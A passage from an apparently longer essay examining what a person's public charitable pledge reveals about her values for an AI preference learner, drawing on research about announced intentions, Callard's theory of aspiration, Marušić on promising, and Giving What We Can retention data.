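Signalling models suggest that a person may get some of what she wants from a pledge as soon as she makes it, which may leave her with less reason to carry it out. Most people would expect announcing a plan to make her more likely to act, since she will want to appear consistent and may have to explain herself if she does nothing. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues tested whether an audience could instead make people do less. They ran four small experiments with students at German universities,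 all on intentions that were part of becoming a certain kind of person.

In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote their two most important study intentions for the coming week, such as doing more statistics. The experimenter read some students' intentions, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. She told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and that she would throw it away. A week later, the students reported which days they had acted on each intention.

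The second experiment replaced self-reports with observed behaviour. Law students rated how strongly they intended to make the best use of educational opportunities in law. The experimenter looked at some students' answers and asked each of them whether that was the answer they meant to give. The rest dropped an anonymous form into a box. She then asked everyone to help test study materials by solving criminal law cases. They had 45 minutes, plus time to finish their current case, and could leave at any time.

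The third experiment involved 63 psychology students, about half of whom wanted to become clinical psychologists. The students stated whether they intended to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and the experimenter either studied the answer or handed it back unread. A second experimenter then showed them a 40-minute recording of a therapist and client, which they could stop at any point.

| Students | What the researchers measured | Intention noticed | Intention ignored |
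|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days on which they acted on an intention | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent on law cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching therapy | 29.5 | 34.2 |

In each comparison, the students whose intentions the experimenter had noticed did less. The differences were 0.60, 1.10 and 0.68 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large. Students who wanted to go into other branches of psychology watched the recording for about the same time in both conditions.

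Gollwitzer and colleagues also divided the aspiring clinical psychologists by whether they would change universities to get the best training. The determined students, who probably or certainly would, watched for 39 minutes if the experimenter had ignored their intention and 28 minutes if she had noticed it. Less determined students watched for about 31 minutes in both conditions. A learner that judged commitment by viewing time would have ranked the determined students above the others when the experimenter had ignored their intentions, but slightly below the others when she had noticed them.

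The proposed explanation comes from self-completion theory, which Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer developed in the early 1980s. It holds that someone committed to an identity collects symbols of it. A scientist might give lectures, advise students, own specialised equipment or describe herself as a person who makes discoveries. When she lacks one symbol she feels incomplete and looks for another, and a symbol makes her feel more complete when other people notice it. The idea draws on experiments from the 1920s and 1930s in which people made to leave a task unfinished could get a sense of completion from a substitute task, provided someone saw them do it. An announced intention may be such a substitute. Once others have acknowledged that a student plans to read law journals, she feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to read them.

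The fourth experiment tested for this premature feeling. Each of 24 law students wrote down three career intentions in the company of two researchers' assistants posing as fellow students. Some students then told the group their intentions, while others rated pictures of landscapes. All then marked a 14-centimetre line to show how much they felt like a jurist, guided by pictures of a German Supreme Court judge that grew larger along the line. The average mark was 4.2 for students who had shared their intentions and 3.1 for those who hadn't. Students further along in their studies also felt more like jurists, so the scale seems to have measured something relevant.

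This supports only half of the explanation. The first three experiments measured what students did and the fourth measured how complete they felt, but none measured both, so none showed that the students who felt more complete were the ones who did less. The fourth also compared students who had just been talking about legal careers with students who had been looking at landscapes. That difference alone might have made the first group feel more like jurists.

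### How secure is the effect?

The samples were very small. Even if the true effect in the first experiment was as large as reported, a study with 49 people would detect it only a little more than half the time. The 11-minute gap in the third experiment comes from just 13 students. The wider comparison among aspiring clinical psychologists was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

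No direct replication seems to have appeared since. When researchers repeated a broad sample of social-science studies published between 2009 and 2018, the results held up for about half the papers, so an unrepeated finding of this size may be wrong.

In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, Glessmer reviewed some of the later literature and found no clear answer. Two of the studies she describes, both co-authored by Gollwitzer, fit the theory but didn't test the effect itself, because neither compared people who announced a plan with people who kept it private. One, from 2023, found that medical and law students with strong but incomplete career identities posted more symbols of their future profession on Instagram. The other, from 2019, found that people who saw themselves as green usually had stronger intentions to act green, but the link disappeared among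 those who had already done a lot and whose values had majority support.

The most direct challenge comes from Howard Klein and three colleagues. Their *When goals are known* (2019) reports four studies in which people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they made it known to someone of higher status. In one, 171 undergraduates repeatedly moved a slider on a screen to the number 50, then set themselves a goal for a second round. For some students, the lab assistant who checked their goals wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral student with expertise in the subject. For others, he dressed casually and said he attended a local community college. According to Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019), students who showed their goals to the man in the suit did best, while those who showed them to the same man in casual clothes did no better than students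 who told nobody.

*When goals are known* attributes this to people's worry about how a high-status person will judge them. A third study found that students who cared more about the assistant's opinion were more committed and more likely to reach their goal. In the last study, which followed 292 students for a semester, those who told higher-status people about their target grades were more likely to achieve them. That result is less persuasive if the students chose whom to tell, because the most determined may also have been the most willing to tell a professor. The four studies had a total of 890 participants, according to Psychology Science Minute's *Goals & Audience*, compared with 168 in the 2009 experiments.

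Klein's results and those of the 2009 study could both be right, although Klein told Ohio State University that they conflict and that the 2009 study was at odds with most research in the field. Moving a slider to 50 isn't part of who anyone wants to be, so self-completion theory wouldn't predict that announcing this goal could substitute for reaching it. The slider goals were also exact numbers that an observer could check. An intention to make the best use of educational opportunities is much harder to check, and the experimenter who noticed it gave no sign that she would follow up. Status alone can't explain the difference, since an experimenter at one's own university would usually have higher status than a student.

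Larger reviews have found that making goals public helps, though they mostly cover goals unlike Mara's. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* combined 384 tests with more than 16,000 participants and found that setting a goal had a larger effect when people set it publicly. However, only 58 tests involved public goals, and the comparison was between studies that also differed in many other ways. About half of all the tests concerned mental tasks such as completing a maze, and in about three quarters, someone other than the participant had set the goal. In 21 tests that combined a goal with a witnessed written contract, which is close to a pledge, the average benefit was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

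Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, found in 138 studies that encouraging people to track their progress helped them reach their goals, and helped more when they reported the results or made them public. Paschal Sheeran worked on both this review and the 2009 experiments, and their findings are consistent, because someone who has to report her progress can't impress her audience with an intention alone. If Mara's pledge came with a yearly statement of what she had given, her colleagues' approval would depend on her giving.

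People also differ in how much an audience affects them. *The Effects of Goal Publicity and Self-Monitoring on Escalation of Goal Commitment* (2020) reports three experiments on people who had failed at a goal. "High self-monitors", who adjust their behaviour to the impression they want to make, were more likely to persist if they had failed in public than in private. For low self-monitors, publicity made no difference. An average effect of publicity, in either direction, may therefore be a poor predictor of how publicity affects any one person.

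On this evidence, a learner shouldn't assume that announcing a goal publicly makes people do less to reach it. The 2009 effect is plausible for someone who badly wants an identity, announces a vague intention and expects nobody to check, but it needs a much larger replication. When the goal is specific and people will hear about the result, an audience more often seems to help.

### Does an audience make a pledge insincere?

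A pledge made for an audience can still be sincere, so a learner shouldn't ignore it just because it was made for one. In the office example, when a firm reputation is worth 4, committed people sign only because of the audience, since without one, signing would leave them 2 worse off. But they would give even without a pledge, and they sign so that others will know this.

The students in the 2009 experiments weren't pretending either. They had chosen their degrees and rated their future professions as very important, and the experimenters assigned them at random to be noticed or ignored. The two groups should have valued the profession about equally, so the difference in what they did afterwards isn't evidence that one group cared less. In the third experiment, being noticed had the largest effect on the students most determined to become clinical psychologists. If the finding is right, the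 people who fall furthest short of what they announce may include some of the most committed.

Insincerity requires something more specific, such as signing with no intention of giving. An uncommitted person in the R = 7 office might do that, but she might also sign for her reputation and then give the full amount to protect it. In that case her promise would be sincere even though she doesn't care about the causes. Someone who signs to convince herself may believe every word of her pledge and still be wrong about her own values, but that wouldn't make her dishonest.

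A person can also value an identity for itself. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, distinguished the love of praise from the love of being worthy of praise. Suppose Mara could choose between giving $5,000 that nobody would ever hear about and giving $1,500 while her colleagues believed she had given $5,000. If she wanted only their good opinion, she would give the $1,500. If she wanted to be a generous person, she would find the credit worthless because she hadn't earned it. She might sign the same public pledge in either case, but only if she wanted to be generous would she be disappointed in herself for giving $1,500.

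The wish for a good reputation is also a preference, and a pledge can help measure it. An uncommitted person who signs in the R = 7 office shows that a good reputation is worth at least 5 to her. The same applies to larger pledges, such as the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people publicly promise to give away most of their wealth. Some proposals for value learning already treat preferences about one's own identity as a separate kind of evidence.

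Preferences about other people's beliefs arguably deserve less weight, particularly when false beliefs would satisfy them. If Mara only wants to look generous, an assistant could serve that wish by keeping her pledge on display while budgeting for 3%, but it would be helping her mislead her colleagues. That is a good reason not to act on the preference in that way, but it doesn't show that she lacks the preference or is content with giving $1,500. If she values her colleagues' respect, she may well prefer to keep it honestly by giving more, or to tell them that she has lowered her target.

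A person may also claim an identity they don't have yet. The law students were committed to becoming jurists, but even the most experienced of them felt only partly like jurists. When they announced their plans, they were describing the people they hoped to become.

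## Can a pledge express a value the person does not yet have?

The law students in the 2009 experiments already cared about law. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for an earlier stage, when people are trying to start caring about something. If Mara's pledge was a step of this kind, the value a learner could infer from it would be only partly formed.

Whether Mara already has the value depends on what it takes to value something. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which a person who values something believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but doesn't value it herself, because it matters little to her. Similarly, Mara may sincerely believe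 that strangers' needs are important, yet read about a malaria ward without feeling much and never think of it when she books a holiday. Watson, who tied values to judgements about what is good, might say she already holds the value, but Callard would disagree.

### The music student

Callard's main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class in order to come to love classical music. She has glimpsed enough in it to suspect that she is missing out, but she finds it hard to sit through a symphony. She uses tricks that someone who already loved music wouldn't need: she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, imagines making a dramatic entrance at a concert hall, and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to a film instead.

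Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls this student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would reject any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music. A preference learner that had only their attendance and grades might find no difference between them.

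Jane's reason for listening to the symphony she has for homework is hard to state. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she overstates her love of it, but if she says that she wants a good grade, her answer doesn't distinguish her from Brad. Callard argues that she can't just give both answers, because someone who fully had both motives would already love music, and it would be odd for her to take a class in music appreciation.

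Callard's solution in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) is that Jane has one reason with two faces, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. The proximate face is what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate. The distal face is the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. Callard adds that someone who acts on a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels that she ought to improve it.

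For Mara, the proximate face might be her colleagues' approval or the satisfaction of keeping a record of her gifts. The distal face would be the importance that strangers' needs will have for her if she comes to care about them as she hopes.

### Self-cultivation and ambition

People often change themselves without aspiring. Callard used to be a vegetarian, and on a visit to relatives in Hungary she kept refusing the meat they cooked. She already valued hospitality and decided that a good guest should enjoy what her hosts offer, so she set out to like meat. She calls it self-cultivation when a person acquires a habit, skill or taste because it serves a value they already have. The change may take years, but the person can see from the start what they will gain.

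Callard contrasts this with her time as a graduate student in classics. She thinks that if asked beforehand what she hoped to get from it, she would have said something vague about "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She did this to learn what was good about classics, not to serve an earlier interest. In her better moments, she began to see the good in classics.

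An ambitious person also pursues a large goal and may need a lot of help, but she already understands why she wants it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) quotes a passage from Callard's book on this point: she may not know how to clear a hurdle, but she knows why she wants to get past it. An aspirant needs others to help her grasp the goal itself. A student who goes to medical school for a secure career is ambitious, but one who goes partly to learn what is worthwhile about medicine is aspiring.

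Mara could have signed the same pledge for any of these reasons:

| Type of change | Why Mara pledged | What a learner could work out from her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-cultivation | She values fairness and has decided that it requires her to give more | Why she wants to give, and roughly how much |
| Ambition | She wants to join a circle of prominent donors | What membership is worth to her |
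| Aspiration | She has glimpsed why strangers' needs might matter to her and wants to understand it better | That she is interested, but not how much she would care if she succeeded |

The first row is a version of the held-value reading, and the second is close to the audience reading.

Callard also holds that people can aspire only to something good. In her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because he wants money or power and has no further value to discover. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this moralises values too much. Her counterexample is the band Motörhead, which worked hard at becoming the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. Callard's restriction would also be awkward for a preference learner, which would have to determine which values are genuine before it could classify a pledge. The aspiration reading doesn't need the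 restriction, because a person can be trying to acquire a value whether or not it is worth having.

### Why present desires may not be enough

Many philosophers think a person's reasons for acting depend on what she would want if she reasoned well from her present desires. This view, called internalism, resembles the idea of a reflective preference. Callard thinks proleptic reasons are an exception. Jane's weak desire for music gives her a reason to satisfy that desire, perhaps by playing a favourite song, but Callard argues that the desire can't explain why she should try to strengthen it.

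Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, makes the argument with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose Mara comes to care about strangers. If this follows from values she already had, such as fairness, the value isn't new, because she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to be an accident, perhaps the result of a moving film, and she can't take credit for it.

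Examining her values and approving of some of them doesn't help Mara. She might conclude, given everything else she believes, that she ought to care about strangers, but Callard points out that she could hold this opinion for years without caring.

Callard escapes the dilemma by arguing that an aspirant's future self sets the standard for her present self. Philosophers tend to assume the reverse. Jane's present tastes are more or less accurate attempts to hear what a music lover hears, and she revises them as her understanding improves. She worked towards her new value, so she didn't acquire it by accident, but it doesn't follow from her old values either.

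In a simple model, the amount Mara wants to give, in thousands of dollars, is w × e, where w is how much she cares about strangers and e is how much good she thinks a dollar does. At the moment w is 1.5 and e is 1, so she gives $1,500. A learner looking for her reflective preference would correct her mistaken beliefs. If it found that charities do twice as much good as she thinks, it would raise e to 2 and conclude that, with better information, she would want to give $3,000. Getting to $5,000 would also require w to rise to 2.5, but no fact about charities implies that Mara should care more than she does. A learner that extrapolates from what she wants now may therefore never reach the value she is trying to acquire.

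The learner might still be able to predict that value. Callard's argument is about what follows rationally from a person's values, and she allows that new values may have ordinary causes in earlier desires. With enough data on people like Mara, the learner might forecast that w will rise to 2.5 if she spends time with committed donors and fall to 0.5 if she takes a job among people who spend freely. Both forecasts could be accurate without showing that the first change would be a success for Mara and the second a failure. Her pledge is evidence about which change would be a success, because it indicates which way she is trying to change.

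### Second-order desires and transformative choices

Aspiration differs from the second-order desires in Frankfurt's and Lewis's examples, even though Jane wants to want music. She doesn't yet understand what she would love about it, whereas the addicts in those examples already know what they wish they wanted. An addict who wishes he were content to be sober doesn't need a class to find out what sobriety is. Hartman's review *Aspiration* adds another of Callard's points against Frankfurt, that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily strengthen it. Successful aspiration does strengthen a desire, though slowly.

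The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about choices that change the person who makes them. Her best-known example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about, so they can't choose in the usual way, by estimating how much they will like each outcome. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about similar choices before Paul, argued that the person has a different personality before and after such a choice, and that any verdict about what to do arbitrarily favours one of the two.

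Paul suggests that one way to choose rationally is to ask whether one wants new preferences at all. Callard objects that wanting new preferences is too general a reason, because it would support emigrating just as well as having a child. It would also do little to explain Mara's pledge, since it doesn't favour giving to strangers over taking up sailing.

Callard also thinks that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit put too much weight on a single moment of choice. As Thomason describes her view, people who become parents first watch other people's children, imagine having their own and try to learn what it involves, so they have already begun to change by the time they decide. *Aspiration*, a favourable review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, draws a similar contrast. On the accounts Callard opposes, a person decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself, whereas an aspirant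 brings it about through what she keeps doing.

If Callard is right, Mara signed the pledge partway through a longer process of changing her values, so its date doesn't mark when they changed. Her reading and conversations in the months before she signed, and her actions afterwards, would be better evidence of whether she was aspiring than the signature itself.

### Is a new kind of reason necessary?

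Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he thinks ordinary reasons can explain it. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it. He started because he liked the challenge, being outdoors and the chance to clear his mind. As he got fitter, running became less unpleasant, and he found he liked things he hadn't expected to, such as holding himself to a course of action in spite of pain. Eventually he loved running itself. Because he had adequate reasons to run at each stage, and more of them over time, he sees no need for a special reason that links the beginning to the end.

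Katsafanas also sees no special difficulty in a reason with two faces. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. He could make the game harder by tying his shoes together or win easily by playing against children, but neither would satisfy both motives. The two combine into a single reason that isn't simply their sum, and this reason doesn't seem mysterious. Jane has trouble explaining herself, but Katsafanas points out that people rarely understand their goals completely. Someone arguing with a friend may not notice the old resentment behind the argument, but he is still arguing intentionally and for a reason. Jane can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she is trying to find out why.

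Wolfson makes a more basic criticism, that Callard neglects the partial grasp of a value that she says aspirants have. On his account, someone with a real but incomplete appreciation of music already has a good reason to take the class, which is that music interests her. She may have heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or noticed that other listeners get more from music than she does. She wants to learn, and that reason doesn't have to stand in for one she will have later.

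Wolfson then considers Jane as Callard actually describes her, bribing herself with chocolate and pinching herself to stay awake. She seems to take hardly any pleasure in music. Wolfson suspects that she feels guilty about failing to appreciate something she believes is worth appreciating, and guilt is also an ordinary present motive. So Jane takes the class either because she is interested in music or, if she isn't, because she is dissatisfied with herself.

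Callard anticipated part of this in her 2017 essay. She imagines a stubborn critic who says that an aspirant's faint appreciation of the value explains her progress, just as Callard's regard for hospitality explained why she began eating meat. Callard replies that the aspirant's appreciation supports her only as well as the spongy mud of a swamp would. She admits that this metaphor won't persuade the critic, so she offers a different example.

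Many students arrive at college with no idea which subject will come to matter to them, and some later devote themselves to one they had never heard of. Unlike shoppers, these students don't know in advance what they want, and their parents and teachers can't decide for them what they should learn, as they could for small children. Callard thinks only aspiration explains how such students can direct their own education. She argues that curiosity doesn't explain it, because people can be curious only about what they know there is to learn. If someone's curiosity keeps growing as she satisfies it, Callard would say she is already aspiring.

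Wolfson could accept most of this and still call the student's growing curiosity an interest she has now. The critics seem to have the better case on whether there is a new kind of reason. Callard shows that an aspirant's present motives don't contain the value she may end up with, but those motives may still be enough to explain what she does today.

The aspiration reading of pledges needs only the first of these claims, and Katsafanas's own story supports it. A learner observing him in his first month of running could have inferred that he wanted fresh air, a challenge and a clear head, and might have recommended steep hill walks, which would have provided all three with less misery. If he had taken the advice, he might never have come to love running. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have had to take into account that he was also trying to enjoy running itself. Its advice would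 have been the same whether that was a proleptic reason or an ordinary one.

The same applies to Mara. A learner can treat her pledge as evidence of an ordinary present wish to understand strangers' needs better and care about them more. But it can't assume that her present level of concern, even with better information, is the level she is aiming for.

The critics give some reason to think that aspiration is uncommon. Wolfson doubts that many people deliberately acquire values that are independent of those they already have. Thomason suspects that academics, who tend to plan their lives reflectively, overestimate how often other people do so. She imagines someone who exercises early because she has no other free time, and who finds months later that she has become a morning person without trying to. A pledge could work the same way. If Mara signed because a colleague was standing at her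 desk, and writing a cheque every month slowly made her care, the pledge would have helped create the value without expressing an aspiration.

### Promising what one may not do

An aspirant has good reason to doubt that she will keep her pledge, since she doesn't yet have the value that would make keeping it easier. This doubt may seem to prevent her from pledging sincerely. The philosopher Berislav Marušić has examined this problem for promises in general, including promises by people who know exactly what they value.

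Suppose Mara knows that few people keep their New Year's resolutions and that she has abandoned several budgets herself. If she believes this evidence and still says "I will give 10%", she seems insincere, because she thinks there is a good chance that she won't. If she believes that she will give 10%, she seems irrational, because she is ignoring the evidence. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that she need not be either, because when an action is up to her, her reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational for her to believe that she will.

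In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with Marshall, Marušić explains that a person can settle what she will do either by predicting it from evidence or by deciding it based on what is worth doing. He thinks she should decide whatever is up to her, and that if she only predicts it, she is denying her own freedom. But she shouldn't ignore the evidence. If most people fail at something, it is probably hard, and she should ask whether it is worth the effort and prepare accordingly.

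His example is a marathon that allocates places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. A friend betting on whether she will run should put the chance at 64%. The runner herself should treat the two risks differently. She can't decide to win the lottery, so she has to plan for the possibility that she won't. But once she has a place, running is up to her, and it would make no sense for her to decide to run on condition that she runs.

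Like the friend, a preference learner can reasonably forecast that Mara will give about 3% even if she sincerely says she will give 10%, because her statement is a decision rather than a prediction. Her poor odds of giving 10% are therefore not evidence that she was insincere, and a learner that treated her "I will" as a well-calibrated prediction would misinterpret it.

Some philosophers think people in Mara's position should promise less. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply to Marušić that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that there is usually something wrong with this, because such promises present a choice as if it were a matter of circumstances. For example, a person who promises her partner that she will try to be faithful implies that something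 might prevent her, when the only thing that could go wrong is that she stops trying.

By Marušić's test, Mara can promise outright to transfer $417 each month, because doing so is mostly up to her unless she loses her job or her rent rises sharply. She can promise only to try to care about the people the money helps, because she has much less control over whether she comes to care. She can read, visit projects and pay attention, and still feel nothing after two years. An aspirational pledge often includes both promises, even if the form mentions only the money. A short trial pledge might suit someone who is unsure about promising to try to care.

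Marušić's defence also applies less well to an aspirant than to his other examples. It depends on the promiser having strong reasons to act. A person who promises to be faithful usually knows those reasons, but Mara only partly understands hers. She may have to rely on the judgement of people who understand them better, which makes her decision harder to justify but not insincere.

### Signs that someone is aspiring

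Callard describes aspiration as a kind of work, and other people can see much of it. Aspirants take classes and do exercises. They repeat the same thing until they get it right, without knowing in advance what getting it right would involve. Mara might read field reports, compare charities or volunteer for one. This practice would distinguish her from someone who signed the pledge and forgot about it, but a person who already held the value might do all of it too.

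The practice should also have a reasonably steady aim. Callard says someone who moves from classics to romance to music seems to be drifting, and someone who wants to "find herself" with no idea what she is looking for seems to be flailing. She makes an exception for undergraduates, because colleges exist partly to let them change direction. If Mara took up global poverty in January, pottery in March and sailing in June, her pledge would be weaker evidence that she was trying to acquire any particular value.

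Aspirants also look for teachers, because they need help understanding what they are after. An ambitious donor might ask an adviser which gifts would bring the most recognition. An aspiring donor would be more likely to ask experienced donors why they give and what they have noticed that she hasn't. Wolfson points out that ambitious people also submit to teachers and examiners, so a donor's questions are better evidence of aspiration than having a mentor is.

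Borrowed motives are the easiest sign to misread. If Mara gives only when her employer matches the donation, or rewards herself with dinner after each transfer, a learner might conclude that she cares about the matching or the dinner. But she may be using motives she already has to keep herself going until the new one is strong enough, as in the example of Jane's chocolate. One way to find out is to see whether she would accept a shortcut, such as her employer listing her as a top donor without her having to give or learn anything. She should accept if she wanted only the recognition. If she was aspiring, the offer should have little appeal, because it would give her the proximate reward without helping her learn what she set out to learn.

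The last sign is dissatisfaction with her own grasp of the value. Callard describes aspirants as self-critical and always wanting to be farther along. A donor who is aspiring might say that she gave the money but still doesn't feel what she thinks she should. This too has other explanations. Wolfson would suspect guilt, and he thinks that someone with a healthy interest in music needn't be dissatisfied with herself or puzzled by herself. Thomason adds that trying to like something and pretending to like it are hard to tell apart, even for the person doing it. She notes that people feel pressure to have certain aspirations, such as becoming someone who wants kale and never doughnuts. People probably feel more of this pressure when they publicly pledge to give to charity than when they privately decide to learn about opera.

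People who know the activity well may be best placed to judge an aspirant's progress. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage in which Callard says that, at some point, it becomes appropriate to tell an aspirant either to try harder or to give up. Those who can say so have relevant expertise and know the aspirant, and they judge by the work she has done so far. An experienced donor who had talked with Mara every month might have a fair idea of whether she was beginning to care. If a learner had only her bank records, its data would show $125 leaving her account each month, whether she was making progress or had stopped trying in February.

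## What do kept, lapsed and withdrawn pledges show?

Mara's record covers one year, but two large giving pledges, Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge and the Giving Pledge, have records going back more than fifteen years. The Giving Pledge's 250 or so signers promise to give at least half of their wealth. Many people in both records seem to have given less than they promised, but anyone studying the records can interpret very few of their cases with confidence.

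### How many signers keep giving

Giving What We Can encourages signers to record their gifts on its website but doesn't require it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, analysed the records of people who signed between 2013 and 2023. In their first year, 59% recorded at least one gift. The share then fell quickly and levelled off, and this formula fits it well:

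share recording a gift = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

Here t is the number of years since the first. The formula gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, and it never drops below 27.8%. Whitfield had only about ten years of data, so it is a guess that this floor holds for the rest of a signer's working life. These figures include people who gave far less than a tenth of their income, so Mara, with her $1,500, would count as recording a gift.

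Giving What We Can's previous evaluation, for 2020–2022, had found no decline in the average amount given per signer, because those who stayed gave enough extra to make up for those who dropped out. Whitfield separated the two effects and found that people who signed in 2009–2012, whose gifts had grown noticeably, were unlike later signers. Among people who signed in 2020–2023, those who still recorded gifts gave about $8,500 a year. That amount hardly changed over time, so it didn't make up for the people who stopped.

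A stable average can hide large changes in what individuals give. If 100 people each give $5,000 one year, and the next year 50 of them give $10,000 and the rest give nothing, the average is the same in both years. A learner that assigned everyone the average would be wrong about all 100 people in the second year.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, revised the estimates again. It found that signers drop out faster than the earlier analysis suggested, so the estimate of 29% after five years may be too high. It also found that people who stay give more over time.

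Rising gifts are weak evidence for the aspiration reading, on which people come to care more as they give. The average signer is about 30 at signing, and a tenth of her salary rises as her salary does. The average gift among those who stay would also rise if people who gave little left first, even if nobody increased their giving. Better evidence for aspiration would be people giving a growing share of their income, particularly beyond the 10% they had promised.

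### Unrecorded gifts

Some signers may simply have stopped recording their gifts. Whitfield investigated this with two surveys. In the first, 48 people with no recorded gifts in 2023 replied, and 28 of them had given to highly effective charities that year. But only about 10% of the non-recorders in the sample replied, compared with 37% of other signers. The 48 had given an average of $4,500 in unrecorded gifts. If all 5,300 or so non-recorders had averaged the same, Giving What We Can would have missed almost $25 million in a single year, which Whitfield thought implausible.

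He then contacted 50 of the people who hadn't replied. Six gave a figure, and all six said they had given nothing to highly effective charities in 2023. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount.

Six answers is a very small sample. Still, people who have kept a promise are usually more willing to say so than people who haven't, so if most non-recorders were giving, more of them should have responded. If nobody who ignored the first survey gave anything, only about 5% of non-recorders were giving, and a little under 40% of all signers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. But the question covered only those charities, so a signer who had switched to her local hospice might have answered zero.

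The records can also overstate giving. Signers could enter a monthly gift that the system repeated until they cancelled it, so some recorded gifts probably never happened. According to Whitfield's preliminary analysis, correcting for this could lower the estimate of lifetime recorded gifts by 20% or more. In an online discussion of the evaluation, Giving What We Can said it had no reliable estimate of how many signers fulfil the pledge.

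### Leaving for good or coming back

Even perfect yearly totals wouldn't show how individual signers behave. Whitfield's curve could come from a population in which about 28% of signers give every year, another 32% give at first and then stop permanently, and the rest never give. In the second group, nearly half of those still giving would stop each year.

The same curve could equally come from a population in which the same probabilities apply to everyone after the first year. Anyone who gave the year before would have a 35% chance of not giving, and anyone who didn't would have a 13% chance of giving. If 59% gave in the first year, the yearly totals would follow that curve.

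In the first population, a signer who misses a year never gives again, while in the second she will almost certainly give again at some point in a long career. Individual histories would show which description is closer to the truth, because about 29% of the first population would have given in each of the first six years, but only about 7% of the second.

Most people who answered Whitfield's second survey said they intended to give in future or had lacked the income in 2023. Their answers suggest that many lapses are temporary, but Whitfield points out that people who still intended to keep the pledge were probably more likely to answer.

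### Why signers lapse

All four readings predict that some people will stop giving, though for different reasons:

| Reading | Why a signer might stop | What might bring her back |
|---|---|---|
| Held value | She keeps putting off the transfer | An automatic transfer on payday |
| Audience | Nobody checks whether she gives | A public record of her gifts |
| Aspiration | She hasn't come to care as much as she hoped | More contact with the people her money helps |
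| Error | She misjudged what 10% would cost her | Possibly a smaller pledge |

She might also stop for a reason that none of the readings covers. If she loses her job, she may value giving as much as before but be unable to afford it. Or she might conclude that political campaigns do more good than charities and redirect her money, without caring any less about the people she wanted to help. Giving What We Can's records would show a lapse in both cases.

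Sincere people also often fail to do what they intend. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments in which researchers had succeeded in changing the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. A typical person in the changed group therefore ranked above about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but above only about 64% on behaviour.

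Random assignment makes these experiments more informative than surveys that ask about intentions and later check behaviour. In such a survey, people who intend to exercise may do so mainly because they already have the habit. The experiments suggest that stronger intentions change behaviour, but only by about half as much. The effect was weaker when people had little control over the behaviour, which fits the signer who lost her job.

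The 47 experiments show that a large gap between intention and behaviour is normal, so a learner shouldn't treat a lapse as strong evidence that the signer was insincere. The experiments are no basis for predicting how many people will keep a 35-year promise.

### Starting with a Trial Pledge

Giving What We Can also offers a Trial Pledge, in which people promise to give a share of their income for a limited period. Whitfield found that about 10% of Trial Pledges had led to a 10% Pledge that was still active. Giving What We Can reported in 2026 that people who moved from a Trial Pledge to a 10% Pledge were much more likely to keep giving than the average signer of the 10% Pledge. Partly for this reason, it more than doubled its estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge, to $5,000.

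A trial might improve retention by changing people. Someone who gives for six months may set up a transfer, get used to living on less, or begin to care about the charities she supports. The last would fit the aspiration reading, because giving would have helped her acquire the value.

But the same result could arise even if trials changed nobody. Imagine 100 people who take a Trial Pledge, of whom 30 would give for life and 70 would soon stop. If 25% of the lifelong givers and 4% of the others go on to sign the 10% Pledge, about 10 people sign, and 73% of them are lifelong givers. Among people who signed without a trial, that share might be only 30%. The trial would have filtered out most people who found that the pledge didn't suit them before they made a lifelong promise.

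A filter like this would remove many of the signatures that the error reading describes. It would also help people who hold the value but overestimate their discipline, since they would learn how hard giving is before promising to do it for life. The data-entry workers' contract choices likewise became more informative with experience.

A learner that only forecasts Mara's giving can predict a higher amount if she completed a trial first, whichever explanation is right. But whether it should recommend a trial to her depends on whether trials change people. Giving What We Can could test this by asking a random half of the people who want to sign the 10% Pledge to try a shorter pledge first, then comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who never went on to sign.

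### A promise that may not be due yet

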